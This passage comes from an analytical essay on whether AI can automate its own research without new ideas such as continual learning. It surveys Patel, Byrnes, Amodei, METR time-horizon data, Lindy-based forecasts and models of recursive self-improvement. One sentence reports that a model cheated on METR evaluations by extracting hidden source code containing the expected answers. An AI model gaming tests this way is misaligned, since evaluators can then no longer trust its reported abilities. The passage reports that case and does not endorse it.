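Patel considered one more way out of the dilemma, which was that companies might need all this training only to produce an automated AI researcher, and a million copies of an "automated Ilya" could then work out how to learn from experience. In December 2025, he called this "super implausible". People had been looking for the algorithm for AGI for most of a century, and he did not believe that a system without a child's basic learning abilities would find it. He added that the companies evidently had other aims, since automating Ilya Sutskever doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides.

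This is the closest Patel came to the argument's third premise, that no system can automate AI research without the missing capability. Eleven months later he no longer believed it. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI systems as good as the best humans at AI research were only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He expected the resulting acceleration to produce systems at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have said this was probably most of a decade away. He attributed the change to three months of debating the question and to AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answers, which made him reconsider how much of AI research might see similar progress.

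Patel stood by what he had said about jobs. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he addressed a reader who doubted that he used AI for real work. Patel said he had spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He still thought it "totally wrong" to look at a system like OpenAI's GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all white-collar work.

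These positions are compatible if AI research requires less learning on the job than other skilled work. It may, since a research agent can run code and measure the results, while an editor has to learn what one particular person likes. But the forecast makes his original estimate seem too late. To match the best experts in every field by 2030, a system would have to learn on the job about as well as they do, or have found some substitute, two years before the date to which he had given even odds.

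### Whether a model can learn by imitation how to keep learning

People replying to Patel often suggest that in-context learning could become that substitute. If a model can learn a user's style from a paragraph, a better model with a longer context window might learn a whole job. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies learning in the brain, argued in March 2026 that this approach is limited because a model cannot learn by imitation how to learn continually.

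Byrnes uses "continual learning" to mean learning that permanently changes a system's own parameters as it goes, and that can take the system from almost nothing to expertise without an expert to copy. His standard examples are the brain, AlphaZero and the deep Q-network, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari video games by trial and error. Keeping track of new information is a much smaller achievement. He says no set of notes could make a 15-year-old the equal of the world expert they might become after 20 years in a field.

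Byrnes's main example is the Atari game Breakout. A deep Q-network starts with random weights and improves over a million steps of play. A transformer, the type of network used for language models, is trained on the whole process to predict the Q-network's next move. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. It may play about as well as the Q-network did at some stage. If the Q-network carried on learning for another 10 million moves, it could discover strategies it had never used before, but Byrnes says the frozen transformer would not.

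The reason is easier to see in symbols. Write the teacher's weights after *t* steps as *w*ₜ. The teacher picks its moves using *w*ₜ, and after each one it computes

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*w*ₜ, *x*ₜ),

where *x*ₜ is what just happened in the game and *U* is its learning rule. The imitator has weights θ that never change, so everything it knows about the teacher's progress must come from the record *x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁ in its context window. To choose the move that the teacher would make at step *t*, it has to work out what *w*ₜ would be, or something equivalent, and then use it. In effect it must run the teacher's learning algorithm inside its own activations, the temporary values a network computes while processing an input. Each of the teacher's updates depends on the one before, so after a million steps there is a very long chain of calculations to reproduce, and a transformer has a fixed number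 of layers in which to do it. Writing out reasoning as text gives it more steps, but Byrnes thinks this makes no difference to the argument.

He grants that an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could do this by searching through every possible program until it found the teacher's algorithm. He also accepts that in-context learning can reproduce a small number of weight updates. But he argues that practical networks cannot do this over very long stretches of learning. By analogy, a language model may be good at imitating a man called Joe, both today and after he has spent a month studying introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics. But it cannot reproduce the process that changed Joe during that month, at least not in a way that would carry over to years spent building a new field.

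Byrnes warns readers not to conclude that language models are stupid or that they cannot possibly scale to superintelligence. He also does not rule out some other way of making them learn continually.

### Replies to Byrnes

One objection is that current models do not learn by imitation alone. RL rewards whatever works, including behaviour that no person has shown the model, and as tasks get longer it increasingly favours models that learn within a single attempt. Byrnes conceded that he had been a little sloppy about this. He still thinks language models get most of their ability from imitation, though he does not feel strongly about it. He also thinks the main argument still holds, because RL training ends with frozen weights too. If a fixed network cannot reproduce millions of updates in its activations, that limit applies whether the weights came from imitation or RL.

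Experiments can test whether a network can learn how to learn by training on records of another system's learning. Some researchers train networks on the learning histories of reinforcement learning (RL) agents and report that it works. Byrnes suspects that these networks mostly learn good strategies from the later part of each history. By analogy, someone who watches a friend take an hour to beat a video game boss, and then beats the same boss in five minutes, has learned the trick but hasn't necessarily become a better learner. As a fair test, Byrnes proposes cutting off the histories while the agent is still improving and checking whether the network goes on to outperform everything it saw.

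One reader reported a similar result on a very small scale, from a network that imitated a simple method for choosing among slot machines. The network trained on runs of 50 steps but kept learning up to step 100. If the result is correct, imitating a learner is possible in principle. But the slot-machine method requires tracking only a few numbers for each machine, while a deep Q-network requires tracking a whole set of weights.

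Another reader pointed out that ten years ago the same argument might have persuaded people that no such network could do eight hours of an expert programmer's work, which involves some learning about an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes answered that a person would have to learn to do this work but a model would not necessarily have to, because someone who had read billions of lines of code could do it by combining things they already knew. This answer is reasonable, but it weakens the case for premise 3. If a model can do a day of skilled programming without learning anything in Byrnes's sense, it might be able to do a good deal of AI research in the same way.

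The reply most relevant to whether a new paradigm is needed is that developers could periodically retrain the model on useful examples from its own work, much like the transfer from context to weights that Kanan and colleagues describe. Byrnes agrees that this would be real continual learning. The retraining would change the weights, so a frozen network would no longer have to imitate the learning process. His argument therefore counts against relying on ever longer context windows, but it doesn't rule out adding a training stage to a familiar network, which would fall short of a paradigm shift.

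Byrnes doubts that the loop would get very far. He thinks a closed system of language models could not come up with useful new concepts and get them into its own weights. When a reader mentioned a recent system that improves at mathematics by learning from computer-checked proofs, Byrnes replied that people made mathematical progress long before they had software to check proofs. He said that time would tell whether such loops will eventually work.

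AI research may suit the loop well. Training new models is part of the job, so an automated researcher would already be running the procedure that changes the weights. Its experiments would also provide outside evidence, because they can show that a new method lowers a model's prediction error whether or not the researcher expected it to. It would get much less evidence about which experiments to run, since a bad choice of direction may take months to show up in any measurement.

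## The view that scaling and reinforcement learning will close the gaps

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees with the critics that current models' weights stay fixed after release and that the models need far more text than people do, but he doubts that either fact will matter much. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he argued that more of the existing kinds of training, together with in-context learning, may be enough to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a large population of AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do any digital work a person can. If he is right, the argument's third premise is false for continual learning, because AI could automate research without it. He also rejects the second premise for generalization, which he expects to improve with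 scale.

### The "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis

Amodei dates the idea to 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He claimed in it that clever new methods matter very little and that only about seven things count. The first four are the amount of computing power, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of that data, and the length of training. The fifth is the objective function, the quantity that training is meant to improve, which must leave room for progress however large the model becomes. Examples include next-token prediction and RL reward, whether the reward comes from a checkable answer or from people's ratings. The last two concern numerical stability, since a long training run can fail if values inside the network grow or shrink out of control.

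Amodei considers this basically the same hypothesis as Sutton's later *The Bitter Lesson*, though Sutton thinks language models are a dead end. The hypothesis is so broad that it would be hard to refute. Even a new objective that taught models to learn on the job would fit the fifth item on Amodei's list.

His more specific claim is that RL now improves with scale as predictably as pre-training did. Other companies, he said, had reported that a model's results on mathematics contests are "log-linear" in the length of training, and Anthropic sees the same on a wide variety of RL tasks. In symbols,

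score ≈ *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*,

where *C* is the amount of RL training and *a* and *b* are constants for a given model and test. Every tenfold increase in *C* adds the same *b* points. A model that scores 40% after one unit of training and 50% after 10 units should reach 60% after 100 units and 70% after 1,000. A company can therefore predict what more training will buy, but each equal gain costs ten times as much as the last. The line must also bend eventually, because no score can exceed 100%.

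There is much less public evidence for this claim than there was for pre-training. Patel pointed out that researchers had published pre-training curves covering many orders of magnitude of computing power, while no scaling law for RL was publicly known. Amodei mentioned company reports on mathematics contests but gave no figures for the wider range of tasks.

### Why varied tasks might produce general ability

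In response to Patel's dilemma about RL environments, Amodei said that Anthropic wants to give models enough variety in training to generalize to skills they have not practised, rather than teach them every skill. He thinks this kind of generalization has already happened once, in pre-training.

Amodei expects reinforcement learning (RL) to generalize as it is applied to more kinds of tasks, just as pretraining did when its data became more varied. GPT-1 learned from about a billion words of literary text, and getting better at predicting that text did little to improve its predictions of other kinds. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, which covered far more subjects, and it began to generalize. Amodei recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression on numbers it had never seen.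 He said RL began with mathematics contests, then expanded to code, and is now spreading to many other tasks.

The comparison is suggestive, but GPT-2 was also more than ten times the size of GPT-1, so the variety of its text may not explain all of its improvement. Developers also have to build each RL environment, whereas the text GPT-2 needed was already on the internet. Amodei's theory doesn't require an environment for every job, but nobody knows how many it does require.

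A direct test would be to exclude one kind of work from RL and check whether the model improved at it as training on other work became more varied. Amodei described no such experiment, but he said that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them.

Outside measurements partly support this claim. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it found similar exponential trends in several fields besides software, though at very different levels of ability. Its latest results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), include tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review,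 describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Designing a useful test of AI is a small piece of AI research, so the first result counts against the idea that coding skill has already turned into research taste. That result doesn't show whether the designs are improving, because they could get much better before anyone at METR wanted to use one.

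In OpenAI's November figures, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Engineers can usually test such code, so a lack of checkable answers probably doesn't explain the low success rate. Training on some kinds of checkable work may not reliably improve performance on others.

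### Pre-training as a substitute for evolution

Amodei admits that it is a puzzle why models need so much more text than people do. He guesses that the difference doesn't matter, because pre-training does more than a human education does. Evolution gives the human brain a lot of structure before birth, while a language model starts from random weights. He therefore places pre-training and RL somewhere between human evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

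On this account, comparing a model's training data with what a child has heard and read is unfair, because training must also supply what evolution gave the child. The expense is also easier to accept, since a company trains a model once and every copy benefits. But the analogy leaves Sutskever's point about skills too recent for evolution to have shaped, such as programming, unanswered.

Amodei expects in-context learning to substitute for the learning a person does in their first months in a job. He said a context window of a million tokens can hold days of human learning. That is about 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. When Patel asked about a video editor who spends six months learning his preferences, Amodei said an AI could study Patel's past interviews, the history of edits and what viewers wrote online, and could ask Patel and his staff questions.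 He thought unreliable computer use was one obstacle to this.

Amodei gave coding as evidence that a model doesn't need to learn on the job. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code themselves, and he sees few complaints that Claude Code hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel replied that coding is a special case because the codebase serves as a written memory, which most jobs lack. Amodei took this as support for his view, because it meant that the model could read in one session what a new employee might take six months to learn.

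The exchange shows that in-context learning can replace months of experience when someone has written down what matters, but not how often people do that. Amodei regards longer context windows as an engineering problem rather than a research one, but a longer window helps only with information that somebody has recorded.

### How confident Amodei is

Amodei said that broad knowledge and in-context learning "may just be enough" for his "country of geniuses", but that he did not know. He was more confident that they would provide a large part of it and generate trillions of dollars in revenue. He also thought there was a good chance that Anthropic or another company would solve continual learning within one to two years, or by early 2028.

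The same month he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he was sceptical that continual learning was "necessarily needed", though he added that "we don't know yet". He also suggested that leaving it out might make AI safer, because a model with fixed weights is the same agent wherever it works, which has made it easier to keep its values constant.

He gave a 90% chance that the country of geniuses would exist within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories. The other half reflected his main technical doubt, about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel, or making a fundamental discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR. He had a weaker hunch, at about even odds, that the country of geniuses was only one to two years away, or perhaps one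 to three. He expected the AI video editor at about the same time, while Patel had given even odds of comparable learning on the job by 2032.

His doubt applies to part of AI research. Researchers can measure whether a new training method works, but finding an entirely new one is more like discovering CRISPR.

Amodei also has a commercial interest in this forecast. Anthropic's value depends heavily on how far current methods will go, and Newsroom America notes that the company recently sold shares to the public for the first time. Patel asked why, if Amodei was so confident, Anthropic did not buy as much computing power as it could. Amodei answered that he was less sure how quickly customers would pay for the technology than how quickly it would arrive. If revenue growth is "off by just a year", he said, "then you go bankrupt". Ma (2026) also reported this warning in *Anthropic CEO Dario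 Amodei explains his spending caution*. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes Anthropic's spending weak evidence for or against the technical forecast.

### How fast the measures have risen

The best-known evidence for rapid progress is METR's time horizon. METR pays experts to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form,

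*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of a task in human working time, and an agent may finish the task much sooner. If β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as *h*.

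| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The first four values are from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last is from METR's November update, which Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. By November 2026, according to Faisal, it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

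The recent values are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR later warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable, and the November update added much longer tasks. In June, METR (2026) also found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

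Sutskever announced the return to an "age of research" in November 2025, between the GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 entries in the table, and the measured horizon has grown quickly since. An early-2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took a sizable share of companies' spending on computing power. If RL uses 1% of the training budget, a company can increase RL spending tenfold with another 9% of the budget. Once RL uses half, a tenfold increase requires a total budget five and a half times as large. If gains depend on the logarithm of RL training, they should then slow. METR's November figures do not yet show a slowdown.

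Progress has also continued on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two versions may not be strictly comparable, but neither suggests a slowdown since Sutskever's remark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double about every four months at 14 points a year.

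Some of the most dramatic results are in mathematics, where software can check proofs. In late November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. He also reported that Anthropic had then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If this account is right, current methods can solve problems that people have long failed to solve, at least where a computer can verify success.

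### Other explanations for the rising scores

Amodei's theory predicts rising scores, but most of his critics would predict them too. Sutskever complained that models do well on tasks that resemble their training and much worse on ordinary work. METR's main tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and scorable by computer, which also makes them suitable for RL. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks involve no other agents and seldom penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary work in such ways. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

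Figures from inside AI companies suggest that agents do much worse on the companies' own research tasks than benchmarks imply. Naam estimates from OpenAI's and Google's data that agents reach 80% success only on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from the benchmarks would give tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap exists because METR's human testers were new to each task and so took longer than a company's own experts would. Naam estimates this effect at up to tenfold, which leaves much of the gap unexplained.

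Even so, the agents are improving at real research tasks. OpenAI estimates that their success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The company warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. If they began delegating harder work, these figures understate the improvement.

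In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a newer test that covers more varied work, with long, realistic tasks in 11 fields that include chip design, finance and law. The firm plans to update it every three to six months. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks, and that every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some scores in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. These low initial scores show that general ability at office work is still a long way off, but Amodei's theory concerns how quickly such scores rise as training broadens.

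Some of the gains may come from methods other than scale. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argued in May 2026 that much of the recent advance probably came from tools such as code interpreters, and from harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports, for example, that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with a specialised one on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently AI systems pick up new skills in unfamiliar puzzle environments. If Marcus is right, scale deserves less credit than Amodei gives it. But a harness is added to an existing kind of network, so this would not show that the field needs a new paradigm.

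Anthropic's own progress raises a related difficulty for Amodei. METR examined the company's internal data and reported in November 2026 that scores on its version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that attribution. Naam cites economists who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the change.

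If METR is right, computing power alone did not produce the acceleration, and the "cleverness" that Amodei dismissed in his 2017 document may matter more than he thought. But that cleverness could still consist of many small improvements to existing methods, in which case Amodei would still be right that the principle Sutskever considers missing is unnecessary.

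## The view that partly automated research will find the missing ideas

Someone can accept the argument that AI needs a new paradigm first and still expect AI to automate its own research soon, because the new paradigm might arrive soon. People who expect this point out that large advances in AI have come fairly often, and that AI systems can now do part of the work of looking for the next one.

### How often new paradigms arrive

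In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues from the frequency of past advances. He asks how far back in the history of today's models the field went wrong. Current chatbots all descend from the transformer, which dates from 2017. The transformer came out of modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, and deep learning grew out of the neural networks of the 1950s. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually say the field went wrong with language models, so the advance they are waiting for might be about as large as the transformer.

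To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its simplest mathematical form, if *a* years have passed since the last advance, the chance of another within *t* years is

*P* = *t* / (*a* + *t*).

The transformer was nine years old when he wrote. With *a* = 9, the chance of an equally large advance is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, *a* is 16, and the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. As he points out, people who think language models will be enough expect AGI to take about three to five years anyway. He thinks the real wait will probably be shorter than the rule suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI systems will soon add to it.

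The same formula also gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance will take more than 27 years. Alexander's list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 and modern deep learning. A bigger problem is that the formula covers any advance of a given size, while the argument requires one that supplies a particular missing ability. The next advance might make training a hundred times cheaper but leave models generalizing as badly as before.

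Alexander expects developers to make full use of a new paradigm soon after its invention. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. He also thinks that companies will not risk a new paradigm while scaling still improves language models. If scaling stopped working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they tried the proposals they already had, after which progress would continue from where language models had stopped. His forecast depends on one of those proposals being right. Sutskever's complaint that the field has more companies than ideas gives some reason to doubt that one is.

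### How much time AI help would save

Alexander mentions AI's own contribution only in passing, but it may be the better reason to expect a short wait. Building better ways for agents to learn is itself AI research, and much of it is the kind of work that agents already do. It includes writing the code that determines what an agent saves from a session, how it retrieves that information later, and which parts of a day's work become training examples. An agent can try a new version of this code and keep it if it improves performance on later tasks.

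An early example is SICA, a coding agent that edits its own program in response to benchmark results. It raised its score on a set of software problems from 17% to 53%. In another, Absolute Zero, a model invents practice problems that it is likely to learn a lot from and then trains on them. Both changes are modest compared with a paradigm shift. But an agent that learned better from experience could also learn faster how to improve its own learning, so modest gains might compound.

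How much time this saves depends on how much of the search AI speeds up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people working alone would need ten years to find the missing idea. AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole search then runs

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. If 70% of the work runs ten times faster, the result is 1/(0.3 + 0.07), or 2.7, and the search takes 3.7 years.

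| Share of the work sped up tenfold | Overall speed-up | Length of a ten-year search | Length if that share took no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 7.3 years | 7 years |
| 70% | 2.7 times | 3.7 years | 3 years |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 1.5 years | 6 months |

How much partly automated research shortens the search for a missing idea depends largely on whether AI speeds up working out what to try. Suppose researchers would spend seven of the ten years writing code, running experiments and analysing results, and three years working out what to try. Agents that do only the experimental work ten times faster would cut the search to 3.7 years. If the split were reversed, the same agents would cut it only to 7.3 years, and speeding up the experimental work further could not bring it below seven.

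Running many tests can partly make up for poor judgement, so the division between the two kinds of work can shift. If one in 100 of an expert's ideas works and only one in 1,000 of an agent's does, agents that test ten times as many ideas will find as many that work. This requires affordable tests and at least one good enough idea among the agents' proposals.

### Whether ideas or computing power limit discovery

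Sutskever told Patel that research can be short of ideas or short of the means to test them. In the 1990s, he said, people had some good ideas but could demonstrate them only at a scale too small to convince anyone. He thinks researchers now have enough computing power to avoid this problem. AlexNet ran on two GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, which he estimated were equivalent to about two of today's.

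By that reckoning, a company with 100,000 current GPUs could run 50,000 transformer-sized experiments at once. Its researchers could not think of that many or supervise them all. Good ideas would be much scarcer than computing power, so agents that produced huge numbers of mediocre ideas might be very useful.

Patel replied that the transformer did not become famous immediately, and that people adopted it because it kept working as they gave it more computing power. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a company with 50 ideas and limited computing power would know which was the next transformer and which would fail at larger scale. Sutskever answered that proving a different kind of idea does not take the largest scale, and that SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and others.

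Their exchange shows that inventing a method can take far less compute than confirming that it deserves a large investment. Suppose 1% of the 50,000 small experiments looked promising, and each of those 500 ideas then needed a test on 1,000 GPUs. To run all the tests at once, the company would need 500,000 GPUs, five times as many as it has. It would have to test the ideas in turn or choose among them, and choosing well requires research taste.

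AI companies already use a lot of computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. It is less clear to what extent extra researchers, human or artificial, could make up for a shortage of computing power. The paper describes one attempt to measure this, which was inconclusive.

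### Where past improvements came from

Agents are well suited to making many small improvements by trial and error, so it matters how much past progress came from such improvements. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to reach the same performance in pre-training by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which ideas were responsible.

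They began with a small modern transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the procedure that adjusts the weights. Most components improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. If they had multiplied together, the small transformer would have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced, but the measured gain was only 7.9 times.

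The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was about eightfold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to transformers made training 352 times as efficient. A better way of dividing computing power between the size of the model and the amount of data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed another factor of 3.7. All the improvements they could account for come to a factor of 3,360. Gains of this kind multiply, so the natural way to compare them is by their logarithms:

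log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 88%.

Two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Small refinements to the transformer contributed little, and the team suggests that future progress may also depend on finding fundamentally new architectures. This weakens the hope that agents can make the necessary progress through thousands of minor improvements.

It also casts doubt on whether small experiments can find the next transformer. A method whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small test, and Gundlach and colleagues note that it could even do worse at small scale but better at large scale. They conclude that a shortage of computing power would make such methods harder to discover as well as to use.

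Gundlach and colleagues' own work suggests a partial solution, though. Their networks had no more than 29 million weights, tiny by current standards, yet the transformer's advantage still visibly grew with size. Agents that tested each idea at several small sizes and looked at the trend might also spot the next such method. The agents would have a harder job than these researchers, who knew beforehand which network had won.

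The 88% figure depends on a long extrapolation from small experiments, and it leaves out improvements in training data and everything after 2023, including the rapid growth of RL. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that most software progress might come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in models since GPT-2 with improvements in datasets over a similar period. They write that a naive reading of their result would credit better data with most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. If that is even partly right, agents could contribute a lot by selecting and cleaning data, which is easier to automate than inventing an architecture. But better data would improve the present kind of model and might never lead to a different one.

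### How strong the feedback is so far

Cunningham and colleagues study the loop in which better AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI. They ask when the loop would be strong enough to make AI progress accelerate without any growth in the number of researchers, the amount of computing power or other outside inputs. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In simplified notation, it requires

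*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

Here *r* is the return to research, or how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. The factor *e* is how strongly more capable AI increases research effort, and *c* is how strongly better algorithms increase AI's capability. Based on published estimates, the team takes *r* to be about 1 and *c* about 6.5, so *e* must be more than 1/6.5, or roughly 0.15. This means each extra point on Epoch's Capabilities Index must make AI research and development at least 15% more productive. The team estimates the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at about 9%.

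With those numbers, the product is about 0.6, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. They describe the calculation as very rough. The 9% is especially uncertain because it relies on AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them.

A much weaker loop could still help a search for new ideas. The paper's equations imply that, if the product stayed at 0.6, algorithms would eventually improve at least 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as fast as they would without the loop, given the same growth in staff and computers. That would shorten a ten-year search considerably, provided the loop sped up the part of the work that leads to new ideas.

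It might not. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training method with two necessary parts whose costs add up. If their efficiencies are *A*₁ and *A*₂, the overall efficiency *A* is given by

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

If both parts start at 1, *A* is 0.5. If AI then makes the second part ten times as efficient, *A* rises to 0.91. Further improvements to the second part can't raise *A* above 1, twice its starting value, until somebody improves the first part. The team calls this a growth spurt, because progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

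They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, as when engineers make a finished model run more efficiently, and less where checking takes many, as in designing architectures. Critics of current methods say a new architecture is one of the things missing. A company could therefore measure a large overall speed-up in its research even though the search for a new paradigm had barely sped up.

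A shortage of data could also slow the loop, since current methods need so many examples. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that developers would need millions of examples of every job, which might take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

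### Byrnes's picture of a sudden discovery by people

Steven Byrnes agrees that a new paradigm could lead to very rapid progress, but he expects people to find it. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. Its design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, and it has let people invent farming, computers and rockets without further changes. Nobody knows how it works, so he concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered.

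Byrnes expects language models to help with the search for the missing ideas only in the way that earlier research tools did, such as Google and the programming library PyTorch. On his view, almost all of the search would fall in the part of the worked example that AI does not speed up.

He guesses that once the new method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. Superintelligence here means AI that is much better and faster than people at working things out in nearly every field. A brain-like system could not get an early start by imitating human text, so most of the hard work would come before the method attracted much notice. He also guesses that a single gaming GPU might be enough to train such a system. If so, small experiments would be enough to find the method, and a shortage of computing power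 would not hold back the search.

The *AI 2027* scenario, which Alexander co-wrote, makes very different assumptions about research progress. According to Gundlach and colleagues, it assumes that training efficiency improves smoothly and exponentially, whatever the amount of computing power. Byrnes says it assumes millions of person-years of research where he expects 30 at most. Automated researchers can make progress much faster if it consists of a vast number of improvements, but if it depends on one insight, adding researchers helps only if one of them has it.

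Some of Byrnes's readers doubted the insight would come soon. One pointed out that neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its core algorithm, and saw no reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years if language models stalled. Another replied that experiments had become much cheaper. A training run with about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000 and might cost $30,000 in five years. But this reader did not think the falling cost alone justified more than about a 25% chance of such a paradigm within ten years.

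Another objection was that several newer architectures, including Mamba and RWKV, match the transformer without clearly beating it. This might mean that most gains come from scale, whatever the architecture. Someone answered that it could equally mean that all these networks share a limitation of the general approach.

Byrnes has since replied to people who think a new paradigm would need years of refinement, as language models did. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that the usual figures for algorithmic progress combine several different things and are misleading. To the extent that language models did need a long series of improvements, he thinks this was because they depend on data and computing power, and he does not expect a brain-like system to share that dependence.

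Byrnes's comparison of language models with ordinary research tools looks weaker than it did in 2025. He cited the Riemann hypothesis, which had a million-dollar prize and no proof, to show that a simple idea can stay undiscovered despite a large reward. If Mowshowitz's report is right, Claude has since helped to prove the hypothesis, which no search engine or programming library could have done. Finding a new learning algorithm is harder in one respect, because a computer can check a proof, while the value of a promising algorithm may become clear only after a large, expensive training run.

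## How large the gap in sample efficiency is and whether it is closing

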